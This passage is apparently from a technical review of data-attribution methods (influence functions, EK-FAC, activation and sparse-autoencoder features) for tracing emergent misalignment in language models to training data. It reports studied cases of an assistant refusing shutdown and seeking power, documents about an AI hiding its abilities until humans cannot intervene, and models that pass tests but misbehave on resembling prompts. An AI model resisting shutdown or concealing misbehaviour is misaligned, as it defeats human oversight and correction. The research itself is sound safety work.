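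Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. In many of these pairs, the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping the two labels instead of deleting the pairs reduced the behavior by 78%, with a small loss in mathematical ability.

The activation method did better than a language-model judge and LESS, a gradient method, when each removed 30,000 pairs. But the judge and LESS did better for the smallest removals, so they were better at finding the few most important pairs. Once the average was available, the activation method took about 12 hours to rank the dataset on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 128 hours for LESS. LESS rescales gradients with the optimizer's statistics but uses no K-FAC or EK-FAC matrix, so this comparison doesn't show whether a gradient method with a better curvature approximation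 would have matched the activation method.

Rosser and Lee included EK-FAC in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed half of the data according to different rankings.

| Ranking used for removal | Share of the bad advice removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
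|---|---|---|
| None (all data kept) | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a linear classifier on activations) | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC did little better than random removal, and the 1.8-point gap between them is about what chance could produce with 800 replies per model. The activation method removed slightly less of the bad advice than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment. The examples with the strongest effect on misalignment seem to have been the ones EK-FAC missed, whereas Paulo and colleagues found the reverse in their mixture.

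The judge's success is easier to reconcile with their results. Rosser and Lee removed as many examples as there were bad ones, so an accurate detector could eliminate nearly all of them. Paulo and colleagues removed too few for that, so most of the bad advice stayed in the data whichever method they used. When a developer can delete all the harmful data, detecting it is enough. Ranking by influence is more useful when all the data look equally harmful, or when the harmful data are too valuable to discard.

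EK-FAC's poor result could be due to the query as well as the curvature matrix. Rosser and Lee used a set of target queries, and the table includes no gradient method with a different matrix for comparison. The table does show that EK-FAC can rank training examples poorly for emergent misalignment, even when the source of the behavior is known.

### When removal cannot reveal the source

Rosser and Lee's main experiments examined broader habits, such as presenting both sides of an argument or telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on 25,000 varied documents and removed the 10% or 25% that each method ranked highest. The model refused harmful requests less often, but for most other behaviors no method consistently beat random removal. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top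 10% for that behavior didn't make the model say it less.

Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of these habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned them in earlier training as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any conversational data can activate that persona. If so, every ranking of the fine-tuning data will fail, and we can't judge the curvature matrix by that failure.

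Emergent misalignment may work in a similar way. In one explanation that Paulo and colleagues discuss, bad advice amplifies a harmful persona the model acquired in pretraining. The influential examples would then be those that activate the persona most effectively, while the persona's content would come from documents outside the fine-tuning set. This would fit the finding that a very small selection of examples is enough. Even an accurate ranking of the fine-tuning data would then identify only the examples that activate the persona.

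The measured rate of misalignment can also mislead, because it depends on the test prompts. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that longer test prompts substantially change how much misalignment the standard benchmark detects. A LessWrong post on *conditional misalignment* reports that models trained on a mix of bad and harmless data can pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data. Removing only some of the blamed examples from a mixed dataset also dilutes the bad data that remains. A removal test should therefore include prompts that resemble the deleted examples. Without them, a ranking could appear to have identified the source of the behavior when the removal has only made the behavior harder to trigger.

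## Ranked lists from large models, read without retraining

If bad advice only activates a persona that a model acquired in pretraining, the documents that shaped the persona are somewhere in the pretraining corpus. To test a suspected document directly, a developer would have to pretrain the model again without it, which is too expensive for a model with tens of billions of parameters. Researchers have instead ranked large samples of pretraining data by estimated influence and read the top documents. Two such studies came from Anthropic in 2023 and Cohere in 2024, which could search their own training data, and both used EK-FAC.

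### An assistant that refused to be shut down

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models anyone had applied them to before were image transformers with 300 million. Grosse and colleagues took replies from an early version of Anthropic's AI assistant, some of which sounded like a misaligned AI, and searched about 10 million pretraining sequences for those that made each reply more likely. The table describes sequences at or near the top of the resulting lists.

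| Reply traced | 810-million-parameter model | 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses to consent to being shut down | Passages on Anglican bishops and Israeli politics that share words such as "existing" with the reply | A science-fiction scene in which the ship's computer Hal seems lonely as the crew prepares to leave |
| Asked how to make many paperclips, it plans to defend its factory against a shutdown | The word "paper" repeated over and over | A passage on a self-aware AI that hides its abilities until humans can no longer intervene |
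| Asked about its goals, it wants power and resources | Text about a Minecraft server where players defend themselves against hostile players | An argument that a robot told to fetch coffee would disable its own off switch |

For the larger model, the lists for the last two replies consisted almost entirely of articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Grosse and colleagues found no near-identical sentences in the data, so they concluded that the assistant was imitating such stories and articles at an abstract level. They considered this only weak evidence against the alternative, that the assistant had learned to plan and was resisting shutdown to reach its goals. The influence behind an ability to plan might be spread over so many documents that none would reach the top of the list.

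The replies came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the influence scores are for the pretrained model, so the lists leave out the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning had caused one of these replies, the method would still have produced a ranked list of pretraining documents for it.

Later work supports some of these findings. Chang and colleagues also found that the retrieved passages became more relevant as models grew, and Dai and colleagues showed by retraining a small model that sentences without a direct example of a grammatical rule can still help a model learn that rule. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the 2023 study as evidence that surface features drive the scores, but that is mainly true of its lists for the small model. Their main and more serious objection is that a document may rank highly because of a feature that merely occurs alongside the one the investigator cares about.

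The Hal scene, for example, contains the words "I enjoy working with human beings", and the assistant's reply contains "I enjoy living and learning". Someone reading the list can't tell whether the scene ranks first only because of Hal's loneliness or partly because both texts contain "I enjoy".

Editing a document and scoring it again shows how the change affects its influence, and requires no retraining. Grosse and colleagues did this to study word order. They invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored different versions of it. A training sentence had a strong influence only if the name came after the description. With the name first, the influence was much lower, and deleting the description made no further difference. They found a similar effect for translation. A sequence of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation,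 had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. With the order reversed, its influence was 0.030, close to the 0.020 for Mandarin text alone.

An investigator could delete the "I enjoy" sentence from the Hal scene in the same way and see how far the score falls. This would show which part of the document the score depends on, but not whether the score correctly predicts the effect of training.

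### How much a top document contributes

In this study, a score of 1 means that adding another copy of a document to the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, making the reply about 2.7 times as likely. The passage about the coffee-fetching robot scored 0.088, so another copy would make the reply about 9% more likely. For the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a document above 1. They concluded that the model had learned these replies from many documents together.

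In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. One percent of 10 million sequences is 100,000, so a list of ten covers very little of what may have shaped a disposition. The list can suggest a type of document to investigate, such as fiction about lonely computers, but it can't justify attributing the disposition to a particular story.

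A low score doesn't rule out that the model learned from a document either. As a check on the method, Grosse and colleagues traced six famous passages that the assistant could complete, and the top results always contained the passage. The top document scored 0.452 for the opening of the Gettysburg Address, but only 0.009 for the first line of *Anna Karenina*. The model probably already predicts Tolstoy's line with near certainty, so one more copy would hardly improve the prediction, even if the model learned the line from such copies.

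### Patterns across many queries

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* makes better use of rankings by comparing many of them. For each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple math questions. A document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence the answers to other slope questions, though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap.

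For the smaller model, the top 500 documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. However, explanations of how to calculate a slope, in code or formulas, appeared in the smaller model's top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions. For the larger model, they appeared for all 20. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from these documents rather than individual answers.

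They also traced control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, such as one that stated the slope of a line and then asked for it. The correlation was mostly absent for these questions, so similar wording can't explain most of it. Someone tracing a disposition could use the same design, with many prompts that elicit the behavior and controls that are worded similarly but don't elicit it.

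In the larger model, the top-ranked document for one mathematical question was unrelated to it. A pattern across 20 queries is more reliable than one striking document because errors in individual scores partly average out. But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every query in the same way, such as a curvature estimate that is too low for one kind of document.

Ruis and colleagues tested several of their approximations on GPT-2, using 32 queries and 4,656 training passages. With compressed query gradients, the scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those from uncompressed EK-FAC. When they also divided the curvature factors into four blocks, as they did for the larger model, the correlation fell to 0.93. Scores from their implementation and a public implementation of EK-FAC had a correlation of 0.993, and the two top-50 lists shared 46.7 passages on average.

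Two sets of scores with a correlation of 0.93 may still produce considerably different top-50 lists. If the scores were normally distributed, the lists would share about 31 passages. The real overlap is probably higher, because influence scores have heavy tails. For the comparison with the public implementation, the same calculation gives about 44 shared passages, slightly fewer than the measured number.

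These checks all used the same 100,000 documents to estimate the curvature, so they don't show how much the lists would change with a different sample. This matters most for rare kinds of documents.

Ruis and colleagues also ran removal tests during fine-tuning to justify using EK-FAC. They compared it with the plain dot product of gradients at the final checkpoint by deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining five times. The table gives the results for the largest removals. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so higher values are worse.

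| Test | Random removal | Top-ranked by dot product | Top-ranked by EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, 300 passages removed: perplexity | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| 7B model on reading comprehension, 2,000 of 8,000 examples removed: accuracy | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 7B model on multiple-choice questions, 2,500 of 10,000 examples removed: accuracy | 81% | 79% | 74% |

On GPT-2, removing EK-FAC's top passages raised perplexity, relative to random removal, three times as much as removing the dot product's top passages did. In the other tests, the differences between the two methods are small relative to the variation between runs.

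Ruis and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-2 trained for three epochs and the larger model for only one, since curvature matters more as training continues. The formula from SOURCE supports their explanation, because after a short run its factor is nearly the same in all but the steepest directions, so the ranking is close to that of the dot product. This could also partly explain why EK-FAC had only a slight advantage when Paulo and colleagues removed bad advice from a single-epoch fine-tuning run.

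### Searching for the source of a misaligned persona

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the pretraining documents behind emergent misalignment without using gradients or a curvature matrix. They worked with four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and fine-tuned another copy on harmless advice in the same field.
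2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many separate features, to find features that were more active in the harmful version.
3. They strengthened promising features one at a time in the harmless version. About a fifth of them made it misaligned. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned replies 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.
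4. They ranked a million web documents by how active each of these features was, on average, over the document's tokens.

This last step closely resembles the vector filter that Kowal and colleagues used as a shortcut for influence functions. The web documents came from an open corpus because the models' pretraining data are not public. Nobody outside the developers knows whether the models saw a particular document on the list.

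Many of the top documents were about villains, domination and coercion, and often came from blogs or fan pages about fictional characters. Features related to sarcasm matched a mocking tone and had no common topic.

Fine-tuning on the listed documents only partly supported them as an explanation of the misaligned persona. Vetter and colleagues turned 1,000 of the human-written texts into replies and trained Gemma 3 on them. At most 4.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, and 32% were incoherent. When the model was trained on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherent. Pairs based on random documents produced a misalignment rate of 4.0% at the same learning rate. The content therefore mattered, but so did the format or phrasing of the synthetic text.

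Such documents may still have shaped the persona. Fine-tuning a finished model on stories about villains may have a very different effect from reading them during pretraining, when the model is still forming its concepts. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution is correlational. A feature that detects villains will activate on any story about a villain, whether or not the model was trained on it. Influence scores can also be calculated for unseen text, but they at least estimate what training on that text would do.

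### Which layers count

With K-FAC and EK-FAC, each layer adds its own term to the influence score, so leaving out layers can change the kind of document that ranks highest. Grosse and colleagues traced the statement that economists often measure inflation with the Consumer Price Index. When they used only the lower or upper layers, the top documents repeated the index's name, but when they used only the middle layers, the top document discussed economic measures more generally. On average, each part of the network contributed about equally to the total influence.

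Yeh and colleagues had earlier recommended using the word embeddings, the model's first layer, for attribution. They argued that gradients from different examples can cancel, so a weight may have large gradients but hardly move during training. They measured this cancellation as the sum of the gradients' sizes divided by the size of the weights' change, and preferred layers with a low ratio.

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) found that this measure doesn't reliably identify the best layers. They added errors to eight language-understanding datasets and fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters. They then scored the training examples separately using the embeddings, four groups of attention layers and the final classifier. For each set of scores, they removed the 30% of examples rated most harmful and retrained the model. Scores from the middle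 attention layers generally led to better results than scores from the embeddings.

Results also depended on how scores were combined across layers. Summing or averaging allows one layer with very large scores to outweigh the others. Suppose document A scores 10, −1 and −1 in three layers, and document B scores 2 in each. A has the larger sum, 8 to 6, but B ranks higher in two of the three layers. Vitel and Chhabra often got better results by combining ranks or votes than by averaging scores.

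The experiments tested the dot product, the cosine and DataInf, but not K-FAC or EK-FAC. They also tested finding corrupted examples, which is easier than tracing a disposition to training data. Still, the result raises doubts about the Anthropic and Cohere lists, which were computed from only feed-forward layers.

Changing the curvature matrix also changes how much each layer contributes to the influence score. Suppose two layers each contribute 1 to the dot product of the gradients, but the curvature is 10 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second. With the identity matrix, they contribute equally. Dividing by the curvature changes their contributions to 0.1 and 10, so the second layer accounts for almost the entire score. Two ranked lists can differ because their matrices weight the layers differently, even if both lists use the same layers.

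### Choices made before anyone reads the list

The candidate pool limits what a search can find. For the shutdown reply, Grosse and colleagues also searched the sequences that their keyword filter had selected. The top result was a monologue in which the body parts of a chronically ill person argue with each other, not the scene with Hal. A random sample avoids the filter's bias toward shared words, but a sample of 1% of a corpus has a 99% chance of missing any particular document. It will probably still include examples of a common genre.

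Grosse and colleagues also filtered their results, because documents often seemed irrelevant when nearly all their influence came from a few tokens. They measured this concentration by dividing the square root of the sum of squared token influences by the sum of their absolute values. The ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and 0.58 if three do. They marked documents above 0.67 as spurious and usually showed the top document below that threshold. They did not know whether the excluded documents reflected errors or real influence. If a short trigger phrase had caused a behavior, this filter could hide the document containing the phrase.

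Normalization can differ even within one study. Ruis and colleagues calculated correlations between queries from the original scores, but divided the scores by the length of each document's gradient before reading the top documents. Their statistical and qualitative findings therefore come from different rankings.

Readers can also find connections that have nothing to do with the model. Crowdworkers judged most of Anthropic's top-ranked sequences relevant to their queries, but they saw only influential sequences. Mixing in random documents would have shown how often people find a connection by chance.

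Grosse and colleagues compared lists from two curvature matrices, using the shutdown reply, the 810-million-parameter model and 100,000 candidate sequences. EK-FAC's top sequence, a talk about Spartan warriors who knew they would not return from battle, shared the phrase "as long as possible" with the reply. The top sequence by the plain dot product was a rambling transcript of a craft tutorial with no clear connection to the reply.

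Here, the matrix changed which document came first, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of curvature. The transcript is hard to predict, so it probably has a large gradient, which normalization could have corrected for without a curvature matrix. The Spartan story seems more relevant to a human reader, but that doesn't show it had more influence on the model. It is also unknown whether the two matrices would produce such different rankings for the 52-billion-parameter model, whose lists seem most relevant to misalignment.
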